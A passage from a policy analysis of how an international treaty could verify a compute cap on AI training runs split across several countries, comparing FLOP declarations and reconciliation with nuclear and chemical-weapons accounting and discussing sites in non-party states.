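Some runs will have no organiser in a state that is party to the agreement. A treaty could then assign a default sponsor state, such as the one where the validator operates or where most of the chips are. The technical body would then have a government to contact, but that government might be unable to act. The validator can move, and nobody may know where most of the chips are until after the run. Voluntary sponsorship is more promising. A group of volunteers could ask any party to examine and register its run, much as a seabed mining company needs a state to sponsor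 it. Sponsors would have to be able to stop the run, because otherwise organisers would look for the least demanding sponsor.

A ban on joining undeclared runs would cover the remaining cases. Each party would forbid people and companies on its territory to contribute chips to a run without a number, or to pay others to do so. The burden on honest contributors would be small, because the network's software could display the number and anyone could check it against a public list. Some anonymous owners of gaming computers would escape detection, but a network that needs thousands of them has to recruit in public, and one that pays them has to offer a currency they can spend. Governments could block its advertisements and forbid exchanges to trade its currency, which would make a large undeclared run much harder to assemble even if nobody identified the contributors.

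The ban should exempt small runs, since a student who joins an experiment below 10²² FLOP poses no more danger than one who trains a model alone. The exemption has to depend on the run's total compute, because if it depended on each person's contribution, all 176 operators of Pluralis-8B could have qualified, and so could the contributors to a run a hundred times larger.

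## Adding declarations from several states into one total

Contributors to an open network can use a run's identifying number to check that they may join. The technical body would need the same number to link the declarations for a company's run across several states. It would then have to add up figures that several operators had measured on different machines, perhaps with different assumptions, and decide whether to believe the total.

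### What each state declares

The MIRI draft collects much of the necessary information, but under separate articles. Article IV covers the advance report on a run. Article V covers the chip register, which a party has to update only every 90 days, so the example run could start and finish between updates. Article VII allows the technical body to make operators declare what their chips are doing. None of the three articles requires a number linking a job in B to a job in C, or a list of the other participating states, though Scher and colleagues leave many details to annexes.

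A declaration that the technical body could join to others might look like this for State B:

| Entry | B's declaration | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | The run's number from the technical body | Finding the other parts |
| Developer | The company in A, and its corporate group | Finding related runs under other numbers |
| Site | The data centre's address and operator | Inspection |
| Chips | 350 H100s, with serial numbers | Calculating FLOP and spotting duplicates |
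| Time | Start and end dates, and about 196,000 chip-hours | Calculating FLOP |
| Number format | 8-bit | Choosing the right peak speed |
| Utilisation | 50%, as measured by the operator | Calculating FLOP |
| FLOP at this site | 0.7×10²⁴, give or take 10% | Adding to the other parts |
| Other states | A and C | Noticing a missing declaration |

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a similar log for a different purpose. They want AI companies to move computing power away from making AI more capable, and to publish how they divide it. Each entry gives the user, the type of chip, the time window and the chip-hours. For a research job, it also points to any AI agent that started the job and to any other jobs that the job started. In a split run, these pointers would lead from the coordinating program's entry to the training in B and C. But the log belongs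 to the developer, so the host governments would see it only if the treaty required the developer to share it.

### Two ways to estimate the FLOP

A data centre operator can estimate its part of the run by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, utilisation and running time. The developer can estimate the whole run using the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token.

B's 350 chips take a little over three weeks to perform 0.7×10²⁴ FLOP, but a larger site could do the same work in days. Suppose B had 5,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers, each rated at 990×10¹² FLOP/s, at 40% utilisation. They would perform 5,000 × 990×10¹² × 0.4, or 1.98×10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and reach 0.7×10²⁴ FLOP in about 4.1 days. Weekly records would be too infrequent for such a site, which could pass the cap by itself in under six days. A treaty could instead require a site to report each time it performed another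 10²³ FLOP. The site would then report every 14 hours with 5,000 chips, or about every three days with 350.

For the model estimate, suppose the company in A trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 3.33 trillion tokens, which takes 2.0×10²⁴ FLOP wherever the chips are. The token count must include repeats, so a developer that trained twice on the same 1.67 trillion tokens would also report 3.33 trillion. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters count under the rule.

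Comparing the two estimates is useful because they come from different people, the operators and the developer.

### Joining the parts

Suppose that all three states file honestly but that two of them make mistakes. The table gives FLOP in units of 10²⁴.

| State | Declarations received | As filed | Mistake | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One, for 400 H100s | 0.80 | None | 0.80 |
| B | One, for 350 H100s | 0.35 | The operator used the 16-bit speed for 8-bit work | 0.70 |
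| C | Two, for the same 250 H100s | 1.00 | The operator and a reseller both reported the job | 0.50 |
| Sum | | 2.15 | | 2.00 |

The technical body could proceed as follows:

1. Match the identifiers. It gathers every declaration with the run's number and checks that each state on the developer's list has filed one.
2. Convert the units. It recalculates each site's FLOP from the chips, hours, format and utilisation, using one table of chip speeds for everyone. B's figure doubles.
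3. Remove duplicates. Two declarations with the same serial numbers and the same hours describe the same work, so C's figure halves.
4. Add the sites. The sum is 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.5, or 2.0.
5. Compare the sum with the model estimate, which is also 2.0.
6. Query any gap that is too large to be a measurement error. Nuclear and chemical inspectors already have procedures for this.

The uncorrected sum of 2.15 is less than 8% above the true total because B's mistake offsets most of C's. A technical body that skipped the second and third steps would notice nothing wrong. It would still reject the run, but if the treaty also had national allowances, it would count half the correct amount against B's allowance and twice the correct amount against C's.

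The comparison has to happen during training. If the three sites work at a steady pace, they will have performed 0.6×10²⁴ FLOP after one week and 1.2×10²⁴ after two. The first week's figures are within the cap, but the technical body can project them to the planned end date and see that the run is on course to reach 2.0×10²⁴.

### How large a gap should cause concern

If each site's figure has a typical error of 10%, the errors are 0.08, 0.07 and 0.05. If these errors are independent, the error of the sum is the square root of 0.08² + 0.07² + 0.05², or about 0.12. The total is then 2.0 ± 0.12, an error of 6%, because a high reading at one site often offsets a low reading at another. Errors with the same cause do not offset each other in this way. If all three operators followed a manual that understated utilisation by a tenth, their reports would add up to 1.8 instead of 2.0.

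Suppose C files nothing. The declarations from A and B add up to 1.5, with an error of about 0.11, and the model estimate is 2.0. The gap of 0.5 is more than four times the error, so the technical body should ask where the rest of the training took place.

However, the gap appears only if somebody truthfully reports the model's size and data. If the developer reports 2.5 trillion tokens, the model estimate falls to 1.5×10²⁴, which matches the combined total from A and B. That total is still over the cap. To make the run look legal, the developer could hide both B and C and report 1.33 trillion tokens, which would lower the model estimate to 0.8×10²⁴, exactly what A declares.

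The number of tokens is easier to lie about than the number of parameters. Under Article IV, the technical body can ask for saved copies of the model, and inspectors can count the parameters in them but not the tokens the model has processed. A model that performed far better than its declared FLOP would suggest might arouse suspicion, but its developer could attribute this to better data or methods.

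The model estimate is also inexact. For 23 published models that allow both calculations, the results differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Since 2.0 is only 1.33 times 1.5, C's absence would look like ordinary disagreement between the methods. The reconciliation depends on an accurate figure for utilisation, which for language models can be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Operators should therefore have to measure it, because a treaty that accepted a typical value would allow developers to hide a whole site.

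### Honest mismatches

Number formats can cause a gap between the site total and the model estimate even when nobody makes a mistake. The MIRI draft counts the 16-bit equivalent where that is higher than the raw number of operations, so one 32-bit operation presumably counts as two. If C performed its 0.5×10²⁴ operations with 32-bit numbers, it would have to declare 1.0×10²⁴ FLOP, and the site total would rise to 2.5×10²⁴. The model estimate does not depend on the format and would stay at 2.0×10²⁴, so the technical body would have to adjust it for C's share before comparing the two.

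Repeated work causes another difference. When machines break down, the developer may go back to a saved copy of the model and repeat some steps, as Prime Intellect did with INTELLECT-1. The chips do that work twice, but the developer may count the tokens only once. If the sites repeated a tenth of the training, they would report 2.2×10²⁴ FLOP against a model estimate of 2.0×10²⁴. The machines that trained Pluralis-8B repeated calculations to save memory, which has the same effect.

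It seems safer to count everything the chips did for the run and to list repeated work on a separate line, so that the technical body can see why the two estimates differ. If a treaty left repeated work out of the total, a developer might describe real training as a failed attempt.

Declarations that end on different dates can also give a wrong total. Suppose A and B report at the end of the run, but C's reporting period closed on day 10. C would declare only about 0.2×10²⁴ FLOP, and the total would be 1.7×10²⁴. The missing 0.3×10²⁴ would look as if it came from a hidden site until C's next report. To avoid this, every state should report a running total up to the same hour and the date its site joined the run.

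Sites with different chips are harder to compare. Dean and Larsen suggest converting all chip-hours into "H100-equivalents" and publishing the conversion ratios. By rated speed, about 111 B200s could replace C's 250 H100s.

A chip's rated speed can misstate how much work it does, though. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that for some chip designs, comparing FLOP/s figures means comparing different units of work. Designs also differ in how they supply the processor with data, which affects utilisation. A chip rated at two H100s does the work of only 1.2 H100s if it reaches 30% utilisation where an H100 reaches 50%. The technical body should therefore calculate the run total from each chip's own speed and measured utilisation, and keep H100-equivalents for comparing the capacity of data centres.

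### Checking declared chip use

A developer and three operators who agreed on a false story could make all these figures match, so inspectors need evidence from the chips. Five of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include reports on compute use, but only three include rerunning some of the declared work to check it.

Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. A data centre records what its chips do, inspectors verify as many of the records as they can, and the data centre tries to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. Suppose B's data centre has 1,000 H100s, which provide about 561,000 chip-hours over the 23 days of the run. If inspectors verify the 196,000 chip-hours that B declared for the run and 350,000 used for other customers, 15,000 remain unverified. At the speeds in the example, those could perform about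 0.05×10²⁴ FLOP, far below the cap.

That is reassuring for one data centre but less so for a network. Twenty data centres with the same unexplained remainder could together provide just over 10²⁴ FLOP. The technical body therefore has to add up unexplained as well as declared chip-hours, at least for sites that exchange data with one another.

To rerun declared work, inspectors take a saved copy of the model, repeat a short stretch of training with the declared code and data, and compare the result with the next saved copy. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so inspectors can only expect a close match. Rerunning even 1% of the example run would take 2×10²² FLOP, twice the draft's reporting threshold. It would also need a data centre that every party trusted with the developer's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart consider hard to achieve.

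Rerunning could also expose a missing site. In the earlier illustration of DiLoCo with simple averaging, three sites moved a parameter from 0.50 to 0.44, 0.47 and 0.41, and the next round started from the average, 0.44. If the third site were undeclared, inspectors who averaged the other two would expect the next round to start from 0.455. Such a difference across billions of parameters could not be a rounding error. DiLoCo's momentum makes the calculation longer, but inspectors could still do it if they had the code. They would also need the updates and saved copies from two consecutive rounds, so the treaty would have to require developers to keep some of these records.

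Electricity use gives a cruder check. Epoch AI multiplies the chips' power by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server equipment, and estimates that specialised AI data centres in 2023 drew on average 1.14 times the power of their computing equipment. An H100 can draw 700 watts, so B's 350 chips would need about 0.5 megawatts at full load. If the meter for that part of the building showed 0.8 megawatts, the extra power would be enough to run about 200 more chips. Inspectors could ask what it was used for, but they could not tell from the meter whether it was used to train a model.

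Counting operations on the chip itself would remove much of the guesswork. Ansari notes that the H100 already has FLOP counters, but its makers designed them for finding faults, and a dishonest owner might tamper with them because firmware can access them. Some researchers propose a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure that would monitor everything going in and out of the chip and keep a count that avoids double counting. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. A treaty that started soon would have to rely on inspectors, reruns and records, such as the billing records that are already available.

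Independent audits could help in the meantime. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would fail if companies tried to cheat, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That might be good enough for their purpose of measuring how a company divides its computing power, but it would be too imprecise to enforce a cap on each run. For a company with 100,000 H100s, 6% is 6,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about five days at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers. An auditor would have to account for individual runs as well as the company's overall use.

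### Protecting secrets

Reruns require the developer's code, its training data and saved copies of the model, none of which a host needs for its own questions. The MIRI draft lets inspectors review code and data at the training facility, with a log of who looked at what, but forbids them to take data away. It also allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. But the technical body must share information about declared runs with the United States and China. A developer in a third country would therefore have to assume that both governments could learn about its run, even if B and C learned only about their own shares.

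Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a system in which confidential data never leaves the data centre. Cankaya works at MIRI and presents the design as a working draft. It would operate roughly like this:

1. Simple devices on the network cables copy the traffic between machines and compute a hash of it. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, but from which nobody can practically recover the data.
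2. The inspectors receive the signed hashes, and the data centre keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some of the records at random.
4. The data centre enters those records into an isolated computer system, which checks them against the hashes and reruns the work.
5. The inspectors receive only an answer in a form that both sides agreed beforehand.

Random checks can be effective even if they cover only a small share of the records. If 1% of the records are false and inspectors check 300, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. Cankaya argues that a government that wants to cheat secretly has to escape detection every time, because inspectors need to catch it only once. This assumes that inspectors can recognise cheating when they see it. A mismatched hash might come from a hardware fault or a software bug, so Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand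 on how to investigate a mismatch until they know the cause.

A run in several countries complicates the design because data has to leave each site. A reader commenting on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, the LessWrong version of Cankaya's paper, suggested requiring every hash of outgoing data at one data centre to match a hash of incoming data at another. If C were missing from the declarations, some of the updates from A or B would have no declared destination. If the run used a syncer, the traffic would go there first, so the syncer's site would need the same devices. The idea exists only as a forum comment, but it addresses the problem of missing sites more directly than any estimate of FLOP.

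Cankaya also expects that a total FLOP figure alone would not be enough to detect secret AI development. That criticism is fair for agreements about how states may use AI. A compute limit applies to the total itself, so the parties need to know that figure, though they need more detailed evidence before they can trust it.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a data centre whose hardware and code both sides have checked, where they could run such tests without revealing the inputs. For the example run, the tests could output only whether the site estimates agree with the model estimate and whether the total is within the cap. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules about computation in data centres today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. Their timetable already allows for runs like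 the one in A, B and C, because they assume that training across many sites loses little efficiency.

### What declarations cannot reveal

The two estimates could still agree if the developer registered each site as a separate run. Splitting work this way to avoid regulation is called compute structuring. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist) derives a way to detect it from what cloud companies could realistically observe. If the same company uses all three sites, the technical body could look for jobs with similar start dates, chip use and data exchanges. If the developer uses different customer names and different cloud companies, the body would have to combine records from all of those companies.

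Declarations also omit chips that a government does not know about or wants to hide. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to matter most when a treaty begins, if inspectors track every new chip from then on.

A hidden site the size of C's would draw less than 0.4 megawatts, far too little for satellites to find it reliably. If the developer also lied about the tokens, the declarations from A and B would contain no sign of the site. Inspectors would have to learn about it from sales records, the unmatched traffic, or somebody who worked there.

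## How arms control treats declarations that do not match

Declarations often disagree even when nobody is hiding anything. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the ban on chemical weapons. Both have dealt with such disagreements for decades. When two governments report the same shipment, each body compares the reports and asks for an explanation if they differ.

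### Matching a nuclear shipment

A state with a full safeguards agreement divides its nuclear sites into "material balance areas", most of which are whole facilities. It reports everything that enters or leaves each area, batch by batch. Suppose a plant in State X sends 1,000 kg of uranium powder to a fuel factory in State Y. Under the rules in the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008), the two states report it as follows:

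1. X reports that a batch of 1,000 kg has left.
2. Y reports that the batch has arrived, and gives X's weight even if its own scales disagree.
3. The IAEA looks for the two reports and matches them.
4. Y weighs the powder, finds 998.5 kg, and files a separate entry for the missing 1.5 kg. This is called a shipper/receiver difference.

Having Y report a weight it has not measured lets the IAEA establish that both reports concern the same batch before anyone argues about its weight. For the same reason, *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016) recommends that the receiver also copy the shipper's name for the batch.

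The reports have to arrive quickly. For example, eCFR's *§ 75.34 Inventory change reports* requires American companies to report a shipment by the end of the next working day and a receipt within ten days.

Matching works much better within countries than between them. Gilligan and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the IAEA received reports of about 500,000 transfers a year. Its software could match about 95% of the domestic transfers but only 25% of the foreign ones. IAEA staff have to examine the rest by hand, so an unmatched transfer is not necessarily a missing shipment.

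The IAEA sends states lists of unmatched transfers, some quarterly and others twice a year, and the states are supposed to find the cause and correct their reports. Gilligan and colleagues warn against letting cases stay open for "months, years, or even decades", which suggests that some do. They blame inaccurate reports more than late ones.

Some mismatches have mundane causes. In one training exercise, a state reports an export and learns two weeks later that the ship broke down and came back with the cargo. In another, the exporter uses the code of a foreign facility that no longer operates. A more basic problem is that states with nuclear weapons report many of their transfers voluntarily. If only one government reports a shipment, the software has nothing to match it with.

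### Testing for missing material

Matching shipments does not reveal whether material disappeared inside the factory. For that, the operator periodically measures everything on site and compares the result with the accounts:

Book inventory = previous physical inventory + increases − decreases

Material unaccounted for = book inventory − current physical inventory

Suppose the factory in Y started with 5,000 kg of uranium. It received the 1,000 kg batch, deducted the 1.5 kg difference, and shipped 2,000 kg in finished fuel, so its book inventory is 3,998.5 kg. If the operator finds 3,994.5 kg, 4.0 kg is unaccounted for.

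A store of sealed fuel rods should have no material unaccounted for, because the operator only has to count the rods, but a factory that handles powder will almost always have some, because every measurement has an error. The IAEA therefore checks whether the unaccounted amount is larger than measurement errors can explain. It combines the errors of all the measurements into one standard deviation, a measure of how far the result typically differs from the true value. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the usual limit is two or three standard deviations on either side of zero.

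If the standard deviation here is 2.5 kg, the limit at three standard deviations is 7.5 kg, so the missing 4.0 kg is unremarkable. A gap of 9.0 kg would exceed the limit, and the IAEA would conclude that measurement error alone was unlikely to explain it. Inspectors can check the possible causes of such a gap. They can also check the causes of a shipper/receiver difference, and the state must file a special report if that difference is extreme.

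A wider limit gives fewer false alarms but misses more real losses. When nothing is missing, a limit of three standard deviations gives a false alarm about 0.3% of the time, compared with 4.6% for two. If somebody had stolen 5 kg from this factory, the measured gap would exceed 7.5 kg (three standard deviations) only about one time in six, but it would exceed 5 kg (two standard deviations) half the time. Only better measurements can reduce false alarms and missed losses at once, which is a reason to have common standards such as the Joint Research Centre's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022).

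### Chemicals that two states count differently

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists dangerous chemicals in three schedules. Those in Schedules 2 and 3 have ordinary industrial uses, and companies trade them in large quantities. Every year each party declares how much of each of these chemicals it imported and exported, broken down by country. The OPCW's Technical Secretariat then compares the exporter's figure with the importer's.

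A difference counts as a discrepancy only if it exceeds the threshold for declaring the chemical. OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) gives a threshold of 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals and 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne for Schedule 2 chemicals, depending on the chemical.

Most declarations of transfers above the thresholds do not match. In its report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) counted 1,613 transfers of these chemicals between parties during 2023. Of the 807 above the threshold, 567 (70%) had discrepancies, which involved 89 states. The figures have hardly changed since 2019, for which the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) gives 581 discrepancies among 817 transfers, or 71%.

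It would be wrong to conclude that 70% of the trade is suspicious. Most of the causes in the OPCW's guidance are errors or differences in national rules, and nearly all of them could also affect declarations of AI training:

| Cause | Example from the chemical trade | Counterpart in a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Units | "1,500 tonnes" means fifteen hundred in some countries and one and a half in others | An operator uses the 16-bit speed for 8-bit work |
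| Identity | A company confuses two chemicals with similar names | An operator enters the wrong run number |
| National rules | One state counts mixtures that contain over 10% of a chemical, another only those over 30% | States exempt jobs of different sizes |
| Dates | A shipment leaves in December and arrives in January | Reporting periods end on different days |
| Route | The exporter names a country that the goods only passed through | An operator sees only the address of a relay |
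| Double counting | A trader and the final buyer both declare an import | A reseller and an operator both declare a job |

States following identical rules can also declare different amounts if they apply a reporting threshold to each company instead of to the national total. Suppose two countries both tell companies to report their trade in a Schedule 2 chemical only if it reaches one tonne. The national totals then omit smaller traders, and in the OPCW's example one state declares exports of 1.2 tonnes while the other declares imports of 2.6 tonnes.

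Under a compute limit, the same mistake would let a developer split its work in State C among several operators, each below the reporting threshold, and State C would honestly declare nothing. This is another reason to apply thresholds to the run's total compute.

Declarations match much more often for the most dangerous chemicals, those in Schedule 1. The OPCW reports that both states declared 28 of the 29 transfers in 2023. This is partly because there are so few transfers, and the comparison is easier because it checks only whether both states declared each one. But states also notify the OPCW of each Schedule 1 transfer individually, whereas for the other schedules they add up a year's trade. When several shipments are combined into one annual figure, it is hard to tell which of them caused a discrepancy.

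### How states resolve a discrepancy

Each year the Technical Secretariat sends every affected state a letter listing its discrepancies. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) recommends that the state first check the letter against its own declaration and look for patterns, such as two discrepancies of the same size in consecutive years. It should then check its own records for mistakes, compare those records with customs data, and ask the companies involved to check theirs. If this doesn't resolve the discrepancy, it should contact the other government.

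Confidentiality laws may prevent some states from sharing a company's trade data to resolve a discrepancy. The handbook suggests that these states at least give hints, such as the port and approximate date of arrival. Some states instead ask their own companies to contact the trading partner. Each discrepancy has a code, so that officials can discuss it without naming the chemical or the country. The Technical Secretariat can also pass confidential messages between governments.

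The OPCW's guidance includes an example of a partly resolved discrepancy. State X declares that it exported 55 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical to State Y, and Y declares that it imported 20. The gap of 35 tonnes is above the threshold, so both states receive a letter. X discovers that 20 of the 55 tonnes were a different chemical and corrects its figure to 35. The gap is now 15 tonnes, which is below the threshold, so the OPCW no longer treats it as a discrepancy, even though nobody has explained it.

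A state can also reply that it has checked its data and found no error. The discrepancy then remains, and the handbook, a non-binding document that requests replies, describes no penalty. Unresolved discrepancies are tolerable for chemicals in wide industrial use, especially since the OPCW also inspects factories. But if each year 70% of the larger transfers do not match, a state that was diverting chemicals would be hard to distinguish from the others.

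### Nobody receives another state's FLOP

The comparison with computing fails on the most important point, which is whether one state's declaration can expose another's false one. When X ships uranium to Y, both governments report the same material, so a false report by one will not match the other's. In the example training run, A, B and C each report different computation. If B declares 0.4×10²⁴ FLOP instead of 0.7×10²⁴, the figures from A and C are still correct and do not conflict with B's. The technical body could therefore add up all three declarations correctly without having checked any of them.

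Inspectors also cannot recount FLOP as they could reweigh uranium, so they depend on records that somebody made at the time.

A similar balance does work for chip-hours, because a data centre with a known number of chips has a fixed supply of chip-hours. In the earlier compute accounting example, B's data centre had about 561,000 chip-hours available over the run, and inspectors could not verify what 15,000 of them were used for. Suppose that record-keeping errors have a standard deviation of 1% of the total, or 5,600 chip-hours. The limit at three standard deviations would be about 16,800 chip-hours, so the data centre would pass. At the example's speeds, 16,800 chip-hours are enough for 6×10²² FLOP, six times the reporting threshold.

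The same statistics make a network of such data centres easier to catch. If each of twenty data centres had 15,000 chip-hours missing, the total would be 300,000. Independent errors partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the total would be only about 25,000. The gap would be twelve standard deviations, far too large to be an accident, even though every site had passed its own test. This would justify an inspection, though it wouldn't prove that the sites worked together.

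### Making states report each other's involvement

A multi-country training run sends model updates across borders, though not FLOP. A treaty could recreate the double report by requiring each host to declare which other sites its data centres exchange updates with, and roughly how much data they exchange.

Suppose the example run trains a model with 100 billion parameters, the sites send their updates directly to one another, and each number in an update takes one byte, as in INTELLECT-1. One update would be about 100 gigabytes. With an exchange every 40 minutes for 23 days, A's site would send B's about 83 terabytes. A would declare sending this amount and B would declare receiving it, as with a shipment of uranium. If C filed nothing, A's and B's records of their exchanges with C would have no match. The same would happen under the proposal to match hashes of outgoing and incoming data.

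Traffic reports would also link sites whose work a developer had registered as separate runs. The technical body could then ask, for example, why three supposedly independent runs had exchanged the same amount of data every 40 minutes for three weeks.

These reports would show who took part but not how much work each site did. The size of an update depends on the number of parameters, not on how long the site trained before sending it. If C's chips did half as many steps between exchanges, C's FLOP would fall by half but its traffic would not change. C could therefore declare 0.25×10²⁴ FLOP after performing 0.5×10²⁴, and the traffic reports would still match. To check the amount, the technical body would need the chip records and the estimate based on the model's size and data.

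A central syncer weakens the check, because B and C then have no direct link to report. If the syncer is in A, C could be missing from the declarations when only A's and C's operators did not report their link. With direct exchanges, B's operator would also have to leave out its link to C. The state that hosts the syncer should therefore have to declare every site connected to the syncer, even if that state hosts none of the training.

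Relays cause the same problem as transit countries do in the chemical trade. The OPCW recommends that states declare where a shipment came from and where it ended up, and ignore the countries in between. An operator cannot always do this for data, because it may see only the relay's address. The developer would have to name the final destination, and B could treat a large regular flow to an undeclared relay as a reason to suspend the job.

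The two reports would also be less independent than those about a chemical shipment. A buyer and a seller usually keep separate records, and the buyer has a financial interest in receiving everything it paid for. In a training run, all the sites serve the same developer, which can give every operator the same false explanation, so the traffic reports are useful only if the operators measure the traffic themselves.

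Even then there would be many false alarms, since companies often copy files between data centres for ordinary reasons such as backups. A treaty could limit the duty to jobs above the reporting threshold that exchange large amounts of data at regular intervals. Some honest customers would still have to explain themselves, and a developer could avoid the duty by making its exchanges irregular.

### Rules for a gap between declarations

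Common units and a neutral body that holds all the reports are as useful for FLOP declarations as for chemical ones. Run numbers would serve the same purpose as batch names, and the technical body could tell B that a link had no match without revealing the other customers or sites involved. The rules on tolerance, deadlines and unresolved gaps need more changes.

Setting the tolerance equal to the declaration threshold, as the OPCW does, would be a poor choice for FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, the tolerance would be 10²² FLOP, but an honest 10% error in B's declaration would be seven times that. Almost every large run would have a discrepancy above the tolerance, and officials would learn to ignore them. The IAEA bases its tolerance on how accurately operators can measure, which suits FLOP better.

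The tolerance should be used only to judge whether two figures agree, and should not raise the cap. Suppose the sites report 0.95×10²⁴ FLOP and the model estimate is 1.05×10²⁴. The figures may agree within the expected error, but the technical body still does not know whether the run is legal. To be sure of staying under the cap, a developer would have to plan a run somewhat below it.

Deadlines have to be much shorter than in either existing system. The OPCW compares a whole year's trade after the year has ended, and in 2024 only 76 of the 102 states that filed these annual declarations did so on time. Even ten days, the American limit for reporting a nuclear receipt, would be too long, because the example run performs 0.87×10²⁴ FLOP in that time, which is most of the cap. A two-day deadline would reduce this to about 0.17×10²⁴ FLOP.

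A compute treaty also can't leave a discrepancy unresolved for years. The simplest rule would be to count the higher figure until somebody explains the difference, and to suspend the run if that figure exceeds the cap. If the sites reported 0.9×10²⁴ FLOP and the model estimate was 1.3×10²⁴, training would stop until the developer or the operators found the mistake. This rule would give everyone involved a reason to answer quickly, which the OPCW's letters do not.

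A hostile government could force a pause in a foreign rival's legal run by declaring too much compute for its own data centre. The pause would be reversible, because the developer could continue from a saved copy of the model. But at MIRI's estimate of a million dollars for a run at the cap, stopping 1,000 H100s would cost roughly $85,000 a day, which is a lot for a small company. The developer should therefore be able to demand an inspection of the disputed site within a few days, and a host that knowingly filed a false figure should have to pay for the delay.

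These rules help only if both states have to report. The IAEA has this problem with voluntary reports from states with nuclear weapons, and a compute treaty would have it whenever a site in B exchanged updates with a site in a country that had not joined. B could declare its end of the link, but the technical body would have no second report to compare it with.

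## Runs that place part of their computing outside the agreement

When a run uses a site in a country that has not joined the agreement, the cap does not bind that country, which is a bigger problem than missing traffic reports. Suppose State C is a non-party and nothing else in the example changes. The treaty then has to work through A, B and D, and its drafters have to decide whether C's quarter of the computation counts at all.

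### What the treaty can still require

Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a 1969 agreement on how treaties work, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a third state without that state's consent. C therefore does not violate the agreement by hosting part of the run, and it does not have to declare the job, admit inspectors or switch off the chips. Under Article 35, a third state can accept an obligation only expressly and in writing, so C would not accept the cap just by trading with the parties.

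Article 38 does not prevent a treaty rule from becoming binding on states outside the treaty as customary law. But customary law develops when states generally follow a practice because they think the law requires it, and no state has yet applied a compute cap.

Article 35 also allows a compromise in which C stays out of the treaty but agrees in writing to let the technical body monitor one data centre or one run. Scher and colleagues cite a similar arrangement for Taiwan, which is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

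The company is still in A, so A can forbid it to train above the cap anywhere in the world. States can also promise by treaty to control what their companies do abroad. A might object that Article 29 of the Vienna Convention makes a treaty binding on each party "in respect of its entire territory", and that C is not A's territory, but the article only stops a party from leaving out one of its provinces.

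B can switch off its own site, and A and B can both refuse to export chips, software or copies of the model to C. D may also have some influence through its licence for the chips already in C. An order from A should also end C's part of the run, because C's operator works on the company's instructions. But if A gives the order on day 12, when the run reaches the cap, and the engineers fly to C with a saved copy of the model, C's 250 chips could perform the remaining 1.0×10²⁴ FLOP in about 46 days. To prevent this, A would have to act against the people and the money as well as the chips.

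### Counting the part outside

Let I be the FLOP a run uses in states that are parties to the agreement, O the FLOP it uses elsewhere, and K the cap. A treaty could count only the computing inside the agreement, in which case the run breaches the cap if I is greater than K. Or it could count the whole run, in which case the run breaches the cap if I + O is greater than K. In the example, I is 1.5×10²⁴ and I + O is 2.0×10²⁴, so the run breaches the cap under either rule.

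The company could easily change that. It could rent 550 H100s in C instead of 250, and 450 in A and B instead of 750. The run would use the same number of chips and take the same time, but only 0.9×10²⁴ FLOP would be inside the agreement. The table shows both versions, and a third in which the company rents all its chips in C, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP:

| Version of the run | Inside | Outside | Counting inside only | Counting the whole run |
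|---|---|---|---|---|
| C hosts a quarter | 1.5 | 0.5 | Over the cap | Over the cap |
| C hosts just over half | 0.9 | 1.1 | Within the cap | Over the cap |
| C hosts everything | 0 | 2.0 | Within the cap | Over the cap |

If only computing inside the agreement counts toward the limit, a company can do as much as it likes outside. A run with 0.9×10²⁴ FLOP inside and 100×10²⁴ FLOP outside would be legal. This rule is worse than counting pro rata among parties, where each host at least has its own cap.

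Counting the whole run seems clearly better than counting only the inside part for a treaty meant to prevent certain models from being built. Counting only the inside part would let the technical body verify every figure it uses, and A would not have to answer for machines in a country where the cap is not law. But under the whole-run count, A would be answering for its company's decision to train a model of that size, which the company made in A.

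The FLOP a run uses outside the agreement should count only when someone in a party directs the run or contributes computation to it. If a company from C trains a model on chips in C with no help from anyone in a party, no party has breached the agreement, however large the run is.

The sites also don't have to work at the same time. The company could train a model with 0.9×10²⁴ FLOP in A and B, send a saved copy to C, and add 1.1×10²⁴ there. The total is the same, so a treaty that kept a running total for each model would have to count later training abroad.

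If the treaty counted the training a state's companies direct separately from the training the state hosts, the computing done outside the agreement would appear as a difference between the two counts. In the second version of the run, A's companies would have directed 2.0×10²⁴ FLOP, while the parties hosted only 0.9×10²⁴. The comparison works only if A knows the run's total computing.

### Evidence without C's help

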